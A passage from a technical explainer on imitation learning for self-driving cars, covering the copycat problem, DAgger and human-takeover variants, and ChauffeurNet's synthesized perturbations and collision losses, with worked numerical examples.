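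Removing all information about the previous action from the features would also remove information needed to predict the next one, because the two are nearly always the same. The researchers therefore also give the adversary the correct next action. If the driver was braking and continues to brake, the adversary can predict the previous action without the features, so little needs to be removed from them. If the driver has just begun to brake, the features must not reveal that the brake was off a moment earlier.

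The full method, which also limits how much information the features can carry, raised the hopper's average score from 293 with plain cloning to 1,086, compared with 1,780 for the expert. The walker's score rose from 592 to 1,296, compared with 2,428 for the expert. With only the adversary, the hopper scored 683, more than twice its score with plain cloning, although the prediction error on held-out demonstrations was over ten times as large. A developer choosing between these two policies by held-out error would have picked the worse one.

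These robots received joint positions rather than images. With images, the improvement was not yet significant, which limits the method's usefulness for a car that drives by camera.

### Extra weight when the action changes

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021) propose a simpler remedy in *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*. They argue that training favors copying the previous action whenever the share of frames at which the action changes is smaller than the training error of the best-driving policy. In the one-hour example, these figures are 0.28% and 0.5%. Developers can't easily reduce the error, but they can raise the share by giving those frames more weight.

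To find the frames, the researchers first train a small network that sees only past actions, which makes it a deliberate copycat. Its squared error on each frame is

$$\text{APE}_t = \big(\psi(a_{t-1}, a_{t-2}, \ldots) - a_t\big)^2$$

where $\psi$ is the copycat's prediction and $a_t$ is what the expert did. A large error marks a moment when the expert responded to something new, such as a light turning green. The real policy then trains with extra weight on these moments. The preparation took less than 15 minutes even on their largest dataset, and the finished policy runs exactly as before.

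In the one-hour example, doubling the weight of the 100 changes raises the copier's total from 100 to 200. The policy that reacts to the scene stays at about 180, which is now the lower total, so training now favors that policy. Wen and colleagues report consistent improvements over all the methods they compared against on simulated robots that used images, and successful imitation from a history of observations in CARLA.

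*Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) compared this reweighting with a newer method by intervening on the policy and counting changes in its behavior as errors. Reweighting lowered the error rate relative to plain cloning with history but only partly solved the problem, and the network's internal features still contained much of the information about the previous action. The newer method reduced the error rate to 16.18%.

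For emergencies, the main limitation is that most changes of action are ordinary. At 100 changes an hour, the 60-day log contains 144,000, of which at most 25 start an emergency stop. A weight that grows with the copycat's error would favor hard braking over gentle braking, but it can't add examples. The weighting also helps when a distracted driver carries on toward a visible hazard, because the copycat predicts those frames correctly and they get little weight compared with the moment the driver finally brakes.

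### Adding speed later in training

Codevilla and colleagues kept the speed input but also trained the network to predict the car's speed from the image. This encourages the network to extract visual cues related to speed, such as free space ahead or a red light, instead of depending on the speed input. The table shows the share of drives completed.

| | Without speed prediction | With speed prediction |
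|---|---|---|
| Training town, dense traffic | 28% | 42% |
| New town and weather, no traffic | 66% | 90% |
| New town and weather, dense traffic | 13% | 24% |

One of the largest gains came on empty roads, so the change seems to have done more than improve reactions to hazards. Some cars still stopped and failed to restart.

The recipe that KE:SAI released in November 2026 controls when the network receives the tempting inputs. One is the car's speed. The other is a set of target points 40, 60 and 80 meters ahead on the route, which a policy may steer toward even when a point lies off the road. Training has three stages:

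1. In pretraining, the network learns to recognize the road and the objects on it, without speed or target points.
2. In midtraining, it gains a planner that receives the car's speed, and learns to drive without being told the route.
3. In posttraining, the planner also receives target points, while the part that interprets the images stays fixed.

Even in the last stage, the training program hides each point 91% of the time. All three are hidden in $0.91^3$, or about 75%, of examples, so the planner still has to rely on the images.

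KE:SAI published a log of more than 50 experiments, including failures. With the same amount of computation, a planner trained first without target points and then with them did better than one that had them from the start. This supports delaying a shortcut, but the experiment tested target points, not speed. A policy could still learn during midtraining to depend on its speed, although by then it has visual features it could use instead.

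The recipe also adds a camera image from one second earlier. With a single image, the planner can measure motion directly only through the speedometer. A second image can show whether the car ahead is getting closer, but it also gives the planner another way to infer its own past motion. KE:SAI lists this input among the four most important parts of the recipe, along with the staged training, the hiding of target points and the flow-matching loss.

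### Causal confusion or covariate shift?

Spencer and colleagues dispute the causal explanation. They point out that in the experiments by de Haan and colleagues, the policy can observe every variable in the diagram. The relationship between observation and action in the data is therefore the same one an experiment would find, so nothing is confounded in the technical sense. Cloning would learn the right rule if it had unlimited data covering every situation and a network able to represent the expert.

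The dashboard example supports their point. At the start of every recorded stop, the driver brakes while the light is off, so the log contains some evidence against the shortcut, but not much. Spencer and colleagues attribute the failure to limited data or a network that can't match the expert, followed by feedback. Because the policy relies on a cue that its own actions control, one mistake makes the next more likely. For instance, if the car brakes by mistake, the policy's input then shows recent braking, and the car keeps braking.

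Spencer and colleagues also report that cloning gave reasonable results when they repeated some of the earlier experiments with better optimization and different networks. In the original experiments, some policies that saw the previous action caught up with those that didn't when given many more demonstrations, but others never did. The growth of the inertia problem with more data may be weaker evidence against their view than it seems, because those data lacked variety and a policy with a single image couldn't observe everything its expert knew. They accept that a hidden cause, such as the unrecorded horn, would be a true confounder and would do harm even with unlimited data.

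In an emergency stop, the policy's first mistake and its later mistakes have different causes. There is no covariate shift when a pedestrian first appears, so a policy that fails to brake then has learned too little from the rare moments when braking begins. A few tenths of a second later, an attentive human would be slowing down, but the policy is still holding its speed. This combination of a close hazard and a steady speed is rare in the log, and some of the recorded examples come from drivers who were looking away and whose next action was to keep going.

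Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, a paper about robot arms and similar machines, describe a case in which more data cannot remove the shortcut. A large model with fixed weights controls the robot, and a human operator takes over when it goes wrong. A small correction module then learns the difference between the operator's action and the one that the large model proposed. Suppose the model proposes a movement of 10 millimeters and the operator makes one of 25. The module should output

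$$25 - 10 = 15$$

If the module receives the proposed action as an input, it can produce the "−10" perfectly by copying that input and reversing its sign, but it still has to learn the 25, which is the operator's entire action. Guo and colleagues prove that, if the module can represent any function of its inputs, the large model's proposal cancels out and this training problem is equivalent to cloning the operator from scratch, whatever the training set. They therefore withhold the proposal from the module. With two hours of human data, the resulting system raised a robot's success rate at inserting a plug into a socket from 10.0% to 53.3%.

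They present the theorem as a form of causal confusion and criticize Spencer and colleagues for denying that the problem exists. But the theorem is compatible with the rival diagnosis. Cloning the operator from scratch would work with enough data and a large enough module, but here the module is small and has only a handful of takeovers to learn from. The result also doesn't carry over directly to an ordinary driving policy, which is trained to predict the driver's action itself rather than its difference from an earlier action. For such a policy, copying the earlier action is only an approximate solution because it leaves an error at the start of every stop. Training can reduce that error if the log contains enough of those moments.

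## DAgger and other ways to collect expert corrections

A driving log can't show a policy what to do half a meter off center if no driver in the log was ever there. The most direct remedy is to let the policy drive, see where it ends up, and ask an expert what to do in those places. Ross and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm in 2011 and called it DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, because it adds each round of corrections to the earlier data.

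### The algorithm

DAgger needs an expert who can name the right action in any situation, and a place where the policy can safely make mistakes. It runs as follows:

1. Start with an empty dataset $D$ and any initial policy $\hat\pi_1$.
2. In round $i$, drive with a mixture of expert and policy. At each decision, the expert controls the car with probability $\beta_i$ and the policy $\hat\pi_i$ controls it otherwise.
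3. Record every situation the car reaches, together with the action the expert would take there, whoever is in control.
4. Add these pairs to $D$.
5. Train the next policy, $\hat\pi_{i+1}$, on everything in $D$.
6. After $N$ rounds, keep the policy that does best in validation.

Usually $\beta_1 = 1$, so the expert does all the driving in the first round and the first policy is trained by ordinary behavior cloning. In the simplest version, $\beta$ is zero in every later round, and the policy does all the driving. Ross and colleagues report that this often works best, although some expert control in early rounds can keep a poor policy from spending a whole drive stuck in one place.

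### One drift, two rounds of correction

In the earlier example, a car that pointed one degree away from its lane drifted 17 centimeters every second. Suppose it drifts to the right and the cloned policy doesn't correct it. If the lane is 3.5 meters wide and the car 1.8, the right wheels reach the lane marking after about five seconds. The expert labels five frames a second, or about 25 in all, with slight left steering at first and more as the car moves farther out. The car doesn't carry out these labels, so it keeps drifting, and each frame is less familiar to the policy than the last. The policy then trains again on the dataset with these 25 frames added.

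In the next round, the new policy drifts at the same spot but starts to steer back when it is 30 centimeters off center. It steers too sharply, crosses the middle of the lane at an angle and ends up on the left side. The human log has few views like this either, so the expert labels them too, with commands to straighten the wheel sooner and then steer gently right. The third policy learns from both mistakes because the frames from the earlier round are still in the dataset.

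In a log of 26 million examples, 25 corrections would barely affect the average loss. Ross and colleagues avoid this problem by giving every round equal weight in their analysis. A developer who starts with a huge log has to collect many corrections or weight them heavily.

### What the guarantee requires

Let $\varepsilon_N$ be the average error of the best single policy that anyone could pick in hindsight, measured on the situations from all $N$ rounds. Ross and colleagues proved that, after enough rounds, at least one of the trained policies satisfies

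$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon_N + O(1)$$

where $u$ and $T$ are the recoverability and the horizon, as before, and $O(1)$ is a constant that doesn't grow with $T$.

In the proof, each round tests the current policy $\hat\pi_i$, which drives into situations that aren't yet in its training data. It may do badly there, but the next policy trains on those situations. With a suitable loss, the average error over the rounds approaches $\varepsilon_N$ as the number of rounds grows. At least one policy must do as well as the average, and the $uT\varepsilon$ bound then applies to that policy.

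The result depends on these assumptions:

- Some policy of the chosen type does well on the data from all rounds at once. Otherwise $\varepsilon_N$ is large.
- The loss is strongly convex, which means that it curves upward like a bowl and has a single lowest point. A simple linear controller can satisfy this, but a deep neural network generally doesn't.
- The expert's share of the driving falls quickly.
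- The number of rounds grows roughly in proportion to $uT$, with unlimited driving in each round. With only a few drives per round, the general version of the proof needs a number that grows with $(uT)^2$.

The bound is therefore useful for lane drift, where $u$ is small, but not for emergencies in which one late decision can cause a collision.

### A kart on a floating track

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track that floats in space. A kart that leaves the road falls off, and the game puts it back in the center. The policy received the screen image shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels and chose a steering value between −1 and 1 five times a second. It was a linear controller, so it multiplied each pixel value by a fixed weight and added up the results. A human supplied the correct steering.

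Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 examples. As in Bagnell's racing game, cloning didn't improve with more data, because the human's laps were nearly all alike. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15. With an earlier method by Ross and Bagnell, which chooses at random among all the policies trained so far, the kart still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds. Fifteen rounds is far fewer than one would expect from the proof for a drive of 1,000 decisions.

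The experiment is good evidence that DAgger teaches recoveries, but it couldn't test braking because the kart moved at a fixed speed and the policy only steered.

### Why a person in a real car makes a poor labeler

Once $\beta$ reaches zero, a human expert in a real car would be turning a wheel that has no effect. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane et al., 2018) argues that people need to feel the car respond to drive well. *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury et al., 2020) describes the resulting labels as delayed and then overcorrected. Sharing control at random doesn't solve this, because the car then obeys the driver only some of the time, which feels like a lag in the steering. *HG-DAgger* compares this to aircraft that begin to oscillate when a pilot overcorrects.

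The harm from a late label depends on the situation. If the label for a drifting car comes half a second late, the car has moved only another 9 centimeters sideways. In the earlier case with an obstacle 16 meters ahead, a policy that learned to brake half a second late would hit it at about 34 km/h.

DAgger also requires the policy to carry out its mistakes in full. Developers can allow this on an empty test track, but they cannot let a car keep driving toward a pedestrian to label the last half-second before impact.

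### Letting the safety driver take over

Kelly and colleagues propose human-gated DAgger (HG-DAgger) as a solution. The policy drives until a person judges that it has entered an unsafe situation. That person takes full control, drives back to safety and returns control to the policy. HG-DAgger adds only the person's driving during these takeovers to the dataset, so every label comes from someone who was actually steering the car.

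The task was to weave between parked cars, spaced about 30 meters apart, on a two-lane road. All the policies began with 10,000 labels from ordinary demonstrations. Five further rounds of up to 2,000 labels each followed. In simulation, ordinary DAgger became unstable in later rounds, when the expert had less control, and Kelly and colleagues suspect that the human's labels had deteriorated. They then used a real car with simulated obstacles, while a separate safety driver watched the road:

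| | Collisions | Road departures |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 1 | 6 |
| DAgger | 1 | 1 |
| HG-DAgger | 0 | 0 |

The cloned and DAgger policies each drove only about a kilometer, so the difference between DAgger and HG-DAgger could easily be chance. The obstacles also never moved. Kelly and colleagues warn that their method doesn't suit tasks in which a human can't quickly recognize danger and react to it, and many road emergencies are like that.

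HG-DAgger ignores what the policy did before the takeover. Expert Intervention Learning, the method of Spencer and colleagues in their 2020 paper, uses this information too. It assigns every situation and action a cost $Q(s,a)$ and trains the cost function to meet three conditions:

- Driving that the human left alone costs at most $B$, a fixed threshold.
- The policy's last actions before a takeover cost more than $B$.
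- During a takeover, the human's action costs less than any alternative.

The policy always takes the cheapest action. A driver who does nothing thus still supplies information, namely that the current driving is good enough.

In tests with a one-tenth-scale car, the method learned to avoid collisions from a few hundred samples of expert control, or about one minute. In a right-hand turn, it needed 311 expert samples out of 1,120 in total, whereas behavior cloning still had collisions after 1,680 samples. HG-DAgger needed fewer, 223 out of 560, but its finished policy steered much more jerkily. That policy had learned mostly from abrupt rescues and had little data on how to avoid needing them.

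### Takeovers that come late or for no reason

These methods assume that people take over at the right time and then drive well. In *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar et al., 2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot arm through three tasks. They tended to step in after progress had stalled for a while, not at the moment of a bad action, and their corrections were worse than demonstrations given from the start. Drivers presumably react faster to danger than these supervisors did to a stalled arm, but their corrections can still come well after the mistake.

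In *Improving While Deployed*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) encountered the same problem on real roads. They collected 11,162 takeovers from production cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai, each with 30 seconds of driving before and after. About 36% of the original takeovers involved navigation, 34% lane changes and 22% obstacle avoidance. Some drivers intervened too late, and others interrupted a reasonable maneuver. A policy that imitated all the takeovers would learn to react late in some situations and abandon good plans in others.

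Ren and colleagues therefore move the human's correction earlier in time. If $p_t(s)$ is the car's recorded position $s$ seconds after time $t$, the shifted path is

$$\tau(s) = p_t(s + \Delta) - p_t(\Delta)$$

where $\Delta$ is a multiple of half a second. The subtraction makes the path start at the car's current position. For example, if the driver began to swerve two seconds from now and $\Delta$ is one second, the new path swerves after one second.

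Some shifted paths run off the road, so the system also considers variations on the policy's own plans. A separate network, trained on good driving and on takeovers, scores all the candidates. A new path replaces the recorded one as a training target only in the six seconds before a takeover, and only if it scores clearly higher. The researchers then tested the policies in closed loop, in reconstructions of real scenes:

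| | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Deployed policy | 70.87% |
| After imitating the takeovers directly | 75.30% |
| After training on the improved targets | 81.60% |

The improved targets more than doubled the benefit of the same takeovers. Moving a correction earlier could help with emergencies where the driver reacted slowly. But if a pedestrian stepped out only half a second before the driver braked, moving the braking one second earlier teaches the policy to brake before the pedestrian is visible.

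### Experts inside a simulator

A program can replace the human expert if the policy drives in a simulator. It can label every frame without fatigue and without controlling the car, and nobody gets hurt. Ross and colleagues did this with the game Super Mario Bros., using as the expert a planner with access to the game's internal state, which could calculate the exact result of each move. Cloning often left Mario pressed against an obstacle, because the planner always jumped well before reaching one, so its demonstrations never included getting free. With DAgger, the planner labeled the situations where Mario got stuck, and later policies jumped.

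An expert that sees more than the policy can also give labels the policy can't follow. If a parked truck hides a pedestrian in one of every ten drives, the expert brakes hard only in those drives, but the policy's camera shows the same truck each time. The policy learns an average of the expert's two responses, and more rounds of DAgger would not close this imitation gap.

*TakeAD* (2025) trains a policy in two stages, using expert takeovers in simulation. When the policy fails, an expert takes over, and a DAgger stage teaches the policy to imitate the rescue. A preference stage then trains the policy to favor the expert's behavior over its own failed behavior. Both stages are repeated several times.

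### Asking for help before a mistake

Querying even a simulated expert on every frame can take a lot of computation. *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang and Cho, 2016) introduced SafeDAgger, which adds a small network that predicts whether the policy's action will deviate from the expert's. If it predicts a deviation, the expert drives and labels the frame. Otherwise the policy drives and the frame is left unlabeled.

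Zhang and Cho tested SafeDAgger in TORCS, a racing simulator, with 40 other cars on each training track. The expert was a program with access to every car's position and speed. After three rounds, the SafeDAgger policy completed its laps on unfamiliar tracks without damage. Ordinary DAgger improved more slowly with the same number of training examples. Even the original cloned policy drove perfectly if the expert could step in, which it did 7% of the time on empty tracks and 11% of the time in traffic.

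SafeDAgger, as tested, could miss a policy's failure to brake in an emergency. Zhang and Cho counted a disagreement between the policy and the expert only when their steering values differed by more than 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1, and they left braking out. If the expert would brake in a straight line and the policy would drive straight on, the steering values agree, so a correct prediction would classify the situation as safe and SafeDAgger would not request a label. Including the brake in the comparison would fix this flaw.

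Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, base the request for help on predicted danger instead. In their system, SAGE-RL, a group of networks predicts what will happen over the next few steps and how likely a safety violation is. The risk score is

$$F = w\,\hat c + (1-w)\,\hat\sigma$$

where $\hat c$ is the predicted chance of a violation, $\hat\sigma$ is the networks' uncertainty, and $w$ sets the balance. An expert takes over when $F$ passes a threshold, which is lower in situations where recent predictions have been poor. The policy then learns partly from reward and partly by imitating the takeover, with more weight on actions that seem much better than its own.

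Hu and colleagues took 500 traffic scenes from Waymo's public data and created dangerous versions, for instance by making another car cut in sharply. The expert was another policy, trained separately by reinforcement learning. They then compared collision rates on 100 scenes that they had kept out of training:

| | Recorded traffic | Dangerous traffic |
|---|---|---|
| SAC, a standard reinforcement-learning method | 21.2% | 43.8% |
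| FNI-RL, which also learns to predict danger | 12.4% | 29.0% |
| SAGE-RL | 8.8% | 13.2% |

The comparison with FNI-RL suggests that the takeovers helped, although the two systems differ in other ways too. Every method also learned from reward, so the table can't show what corrections would achieve alone.

A smaller test with a real indoor robot comes closer to answering that question. In two scenarios with a moving obstacle, each attempted 20 times per method, a cloned policy reached the goal 8 and 7 times, HG-DAgger 16 and 17 times, and SAGE-RL every time. Corrections can evidently improve responses to moving hazards when the hazard appears in every trial. However, the robot moved at less than half a meter per second, so it could stop almost immediately.

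### What corrections add for emergencies

On ordinary roads, DAgger collects far more recoveries than emergencies. If a policy drives for 1,440 hours and drifts out of position once a minute, the expert can label 86,400 recoveries. At the 100-Car rate for human drivers, the same hours would contain about 25 near-crashes. A policy that follows other cars too closely will cause some extra emergencies, which DAgger does collect, but DAgger doesn't make pedestrians step out more often. Unless somebody stages the hazard, collecting twice as many emergencies requires twice as much driving.

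When an emergency does occur, full DAgger labeling gives much more useful data than a human's own stop. Suppose a car is traveling at 15 meters per second with an obstacle 40 meters ahead. If a human drives, only the first frame of the stop teaches a policy to start braking. If the policy drives and fails to brake, it covers the 40 meters in 2.7 seconds. At five examples a second, the expert labels about 13 frames in which the car holds its speed and the right answer is to brake. These examples are direct evidence against the copycat shortcut, but they are safe to collect only in a simulator or with a dummy obstacle.

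A safety driver would cut that sequence short. To stop within distance $d$ from speed $v$, a car must brake at $v^2/2d$. If the driver takes over at 40 meters, the stop requires only

$$\frac{15^2}{2 \times 40} \approx 2.8 \text{ m/s}^2$$

which is well below the 0.5 g that the 100-Car analysts used as a guideline for near-crashes. At 16 meters, it would require 7 m/s². A careful driver thus turns a possible emergency stop into a firm but ordinary one, and the log never shows what to do with 16 meters left.

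In *CoReVLA*, Fang, Cui and colleagues (2025) illustrate both the benefit and the drawback of such caution. They adapted a large vision-language model to driving and tested it in a simulator. When the model crashed or got stuck, they replayed the scene with a human in a virtual-reality headset, who could take over. Each takeover gave a pair of actions, the human's and the model's, and preference training made the model more likely to choose the human's.

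In one scene, the original model accelerated and hit a pedestrian who suddenly emerged from roadside vegetation. The human slowed down on reaching the vegetation, before anyone was visible, and could then brake safely. After training, the model also slowed down in a different scene where a stopped vehicle blocked the view. Its success rate on Dev10, a small subset of the driving benchmark Bench2Drive, rose from 20% to 50%. If Dev10 has ten scenarios, as its name suggests, the model succeeded in five instead of two.

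Slowing down early is often better than braking hard at the last second. Hard braking stops a car within 1.6 meters from 5 meters per second, and within 6.3 meters from twice that speed. But the human in the headset was watching a scene where the model had already failed, and the vegetation was a reason to be careful. There may be no such warning before a pedestrian steps off an open sidewalk 15 meters ahead, and training data from cautious takeovers still contains very few examples of the hard braking the policy then needs.

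## ChauffeurNet and the use of synthesized perturbations

Collecting corrections takes an expert's time in every round. Developers can also make off-center examples from recorded drives by changing the car's position in the data and working out how it should get back, an idea that dates from the early days of learned driving.

### Shifted images and offset cameras

*Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (Pomerleau, 1990) describes how the neural network ALVINN learned to steer a van in about five minutes while a person drove it at 4 miles per hour. The person kept the van well centered, so the driving lacked examples of recovery. To add them, Pomerleau's software shifted and rotated each camera image to make 14 more, in which the van appeared up to 1.25 meters to one side and turned by up to 6 degrees.

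Each new image needed its own steering label. Pomerleau chose the steering that would take the van from its pretended position to the point the driver had been heading for, a fixed distance ahead. Suppose that this point is 20 meters ahead on a straight road and that the image places the van half a meter too far right. The van must then follow a left-hand arc with a radius of

$$\frac{20^2 + 0.5^2}{2 \times 0.5} \approx 400 \text{ meters}$$

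which is a very gentle turn.

Pomerleau trained a separate network on laser range images to swerve around obstacles. When this network produced a sharp steering command, a simple rule let it take over from the road-following network.

In 2016, NVIDIA also used shifted images to train a network that steered a car from camera images. Two extra cameras, to the left and right of the main one, recorded what the main camera would have seen if the car had been off center. Software generated the views in between, and NVIDIA paired every shifted image with steering that would guide the car back to the middle of the lane.

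The software had no information about the three-dimensional shape of the scene, so it treated everything below the horizon as flat ground and everything above it as infinitely far away. This distorts cars, poles, trees and buildings. NVIDIA found that the distortions did little harm, which is plausible for lane keeping because it depends mostly on the flat road surface. But a policy that has to estimate the distance to a braking car needs an accurate image of that car.

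### The road from above

Waymo's ChauffeurNet avoids the problem because its policy receives a top-down map instead of camera images. A separate perception system detects other road users, and software draws them on the map. Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) used this setup to try to make imitation good enough to drive a real car without expert corrections or reinforcement learning.

The map covers 80 by 80 meters, in pixels 20 centimeters wide. It extends 64 meters ahead of the car and 40 meters to each side. Its layers show:

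- lanes, curbs, crosswalks and stop signs
- traffic lights and other road users over the past second, with each road user drawn as a box
- speed limits and the intended route
- the car's own outline and its positions over the past eight seconds

The network uses these layers to predict ten future positions, 0.2 seconds apart, each with a heading and a speed. Another program turns this two-second path into steering, throttle and brake commands.

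Bansal and colleagues report 30 million training examples in their abstract and about 26 million in their experiments, and equate both figures with about 60 days of driving. The smaller figure fits better, since 60 days at five examples a second is 25.9 million. They left out long stops. They also left out all highway driving, because highways require a longer view.

Plain cloning was not enough, even with this much data and no need to interpret images. The cloned policy got stuck behind a parked vehicle on a narrow street or hit it, although there was room to pass.

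### Building a drift and a way back

Changing the car's position is easy on a map, because the software only has to redraw the layers around a new point. ChauffeurNet's developers made each perturbed example in four steps:

1. Take a recorded stretch of driving and keep its start and end fixed.
2. Move the car's current position, which is the midpoint, by up to half a meter forward or backward and up to half a meter sideways. Turn its heading by up to 60 degrees.
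3. Fit a smooth path through the start, the new midpoint and the end.
4. Discard the example if the path bends too sharply.

The first half of the perturbed path serves as the car's past motion and takes it off course. The second half leads back to where the human drove, and the policy learns to predict this half.

Suppose that a car traveling at 36 km/h is half a meter to the right of the lane center but still parallel to the lane. If it returns to the center over two seconds along a smooth S-shaped curve, its sideways acceleration peaks at

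$$\frac{6 \times 0.5}{2^2} = 0.75 \text{ m/s}^2$$

This is less than a tenth of the 8 m/s² deceleration of an emergency stop. The larger heading errors make sense only at low speed. At 36 km/h, a car pointing 60 degrees away from its lane would move more than 6 meters sideways before it was parallel to the lane again, even if its tires could provide 8 m/s² of cornering. Step 4 removes such impractical paths.

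Bansal and colleagues gave each perturbed example a tenth of the weight of a real one so that the policy would not learn to drive off course. They kept perturbed paths that ran into other vehicles or off the road, because the recorded driving contained no collisions and they wanted the policy to train on some.

### Penalties for collisions and leaving the road

Imitating a path that runs through a parked car would be a bad lesson on its own. ChauffeurNet therefore has extra losses for events that are bad regardless of what the human did. The collision loss for future step $k$ is

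$$L_{\text{collision}} = \frac{1}{WH}\sum_{x,y} B_k(x,y)\, \text{Obj}_k(x,y)$$

$B_k(x,y)$ is the predicted probability that the car will cover the pixel at $(x,y)$, and $\text{Obj}_k(x,y)$ is 1 if another road user covers that pixel in the recording and 0 otherwise. $W$ and $H$ are the map's width and height in pixels. The loss for leaving the road works the same way:

$$L_{\text{on-road}} = \frac{1}{WH}\sum_{x,y} B_k(x,y)\,\big(1 - \text{Road}(x,y)\big)$$

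where $\text{Road}(x,y)$ is 1 on the road and 0 elsewhere. Another loss penalizes departures from the shape of the target path, whatever the speed. Two more train the network to predict where other road users will go and which pixels are road.

With real examples alone, the collision loss would soon stop changing the network. The human never hit anything, so once the policy predicts paths close to the human's, its predicted outline no longer overlaps with other road users and the loss is near zero. A perturbed path that crosses a parked car keeps the overlap in the data. Throughout training, the imitation loss pulls the prediction toward that path while the collision loss pushes it away.

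These losses add information about harm that cloning lacks, but they measure harm crudely. If the predicted outline overlaps a parked car by 40 centimeters along 2 meters of its side, it covers 20 of the car's pixels. A pedestrian drawn as a half-meter square covers only about 6. The penalty for scraping the parked car is therefore about three times the penalty for running over the pedestrian, and neither depends on the speed of impact.

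### Two kinds of dropout

ChauffeurNet's training also uses dropout, which removes the car's past positions from the map in a random half of the examples and leaves only the current one. This counters the copycat problem, which Bansal and colleagues illustrate with a policy that stops at a stop sign only if it has already been slowing down.

Imitation dropout removes part of the loss instead of part of the input. The total loss for one example is

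$$L = w_{\text{imit}} \sum L_{\text{imitation}} + w_{\text{env}} \sum L_{\text{environment}}$$

The environment losses cover collisions, road edges, path shape and the two extra predictions. With imitation dropout, $w_{\text{imit}}$ is randomly 0 or 1 for each example. When it is 0, the policy can leave the human's path to avoid a collision.

### Five models and three tests

To find out which of these additions mattered, Bansal and colleagues trained five models, called M0 to M4, and let each one drive in simulation. All five could stop for stop signs and red lights and follow a lane. Three harder tests, with 20 variations each, separated them. The first required the car to pass a parked vehicle. The second started the car off center and at an angle as it approached a curve. Results for these two were:

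| Model | Training | Passing a parked car | Recovering from a displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| M0 | Cloning with past-motion dropout | Hit it about half the time and sometimes got stuck | Never |
| M1 | M0 plus perturbed examples | Hit it about half the time | In the slower half of runs |
| M2 | M1 plus environment losses | Hit it about half the time | In the slower half of runs |
| M3 | M2 with imitation at half weight | Hit it about half the time | Always |
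| M4 | M2 with imitation dropout | Hit it in 10% of runs | Always |

The displacement test gives the clearest result. M0, trained on 60 days of good driving, never recovered, and adding perturbed examples alone fixed the slower half of the runs. This is strong evidence that the log lacked recoveries and that constructed ones can fill the gap.

M4's two collisions with the parked car may have been unavoidable. In some variations, M4 approached too fast to steer around the parked car in time, and nobody measured how well an ideal driver would have done.

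M4's large improvement over M3 in this test is harder to explain. If $w_{\text{imit}}$ in M4 is 0 half the time and 1 the other half, its average is 0.5, the same as M3's fixed weight, so the two models have the same expected loss. The difference must come from how random weights affect training, or partly from chance.

In the third test, a slower car traveled ahead at a constant speed on a straight road. M3 did better than M4. Some models stopped and stayed stopped, and most hit the other car when the difference in speed was greatest. In the two variations with the greatest difference, M4 tried to pass too aggressively and grazed the left edge of the road.

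This test is the closest of the three to an emergency, and the model that had learned to recover from every displacement failed the test's most urgent variations. The kind of emergency is also unusual, since hardly any of the 100-Car near-crashes involved a vehicle ahead moving at a steady lower speed.

Every model used past-motion dropout, so the comparison can't show how much it helped. In a separate test, M4 behaved correctly in all 20 scenes with and without a stop sign, and in all 20 with and without other vehicles, which suggests that it at least responded to the right cues. Bansal and colleagues also put M4 in a real car, where it handled stop signs and turns and drove for long periods without drifting off its path.

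They list several remaining failures:

- The model couldn't merge well at T-junctions or turn off fast roads, because its view was too short. A car approaching from the side at 72 km/h crosses the visible 40 meters in two seconds.
- It couldn't make U-turns or handle cul-de-sacs, which would have required more examples.
- It sometimes got stuck while edging past something at low speed, or planned a turn too wide to complete.
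- It could be too aggressive in rare situations, for instance when it tried to pass a slow vehicle.

### The better driver had the worse score

M0 was the worst driver of the five models, but in an open-loop test on 10,000 examples of ordinary human driving, its predicted positions were closer to the recorded ones than M4's were. A developer choosing between the two by prediction error would have picked M0, which never recovered from a displacement. The same reversal occurred in the *Grand Theft Auto V* experiments.

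M4's higher error is unsurprising, because its training emphasized imitating the human driver less and driving safely more. In ordinary scenes, where the human already drives safely, that emphasis does not reduce the error.

Open-loop tests can reveal the problem if they start from perturbed situations. When Bansal and colleagues tested M0 and M1 on perturbed examples, M0 had the larger error because it didn't steer back to the original path. Such a test needs no simulator, so developers can use it early on to check for missing recoveries.

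A more recent result shows how little ordinary test scenes reveal about reactions to hazards. *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares several planners, including a very simple one that has no cameras or other sensors for its surroundings and relies on the car's own status, such as its speed. On the standard NAVSIM test, this planner scored 93.1 out of 100 for avoiding at-fault collisions. A policy can evidently get through most of these scenes without detecting other road users.

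### What a displaced car can't teach

ChauffeurNet's perturbations move only the policy's own car. Other road users follow their recorded paths, both in the perturbed training examples and when the policy drives through logged scenes in simulation. If the policy brakes earlier than the human did, the car behind doesn't react and may hit the policy's car.

ChauffeurNet's synthesized perturbations move the car but leave the rest of the recorded scene unchanged. This hardly matters when the car drifts within its lane, because the lane markings are in the same place wherever the car goes. But moving the car can't add a pedestrian who wasn't in the recording.

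Moving the car half a meter closer to an existing hazard adds little urgency, because at 36 km/h the car covers that distance in a twentieth of a second. A developer would have to move the car many meters to turn a comfortable stop into an emergency, and the original path would then no longer be the right one to imitate.

Perturbing the emergencies already in the log doesn't solve the problem. Ten perturbed copies of each of the 25 or so near-crashes, each weighted at a tenth of normal, would together count only as much as one extra copy of the original, and the log would still contain the same 25 hazards. Each constructed path also ends where the human ended up, so if the human braked late, the path is likely to include the late braking.

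The perturbed collisions with parked cars come closest to teaching evasion, because the policy learns not to continue toward an obstacle. But in these examples its own car has gone off course, and a small steering correction is often enough. Bansal and colleagues expected that rare and highly interactive situations would require exploration in simulation, perhaps with reinforcement learning.

### Disturbing the driver while the recorder runs

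A constructed path is only a guess at what a good driver would do, whereas disturbing the car while an expert drives produces real recoveries. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) adds random noise to the expert's commands, and the expert has to correct the result.

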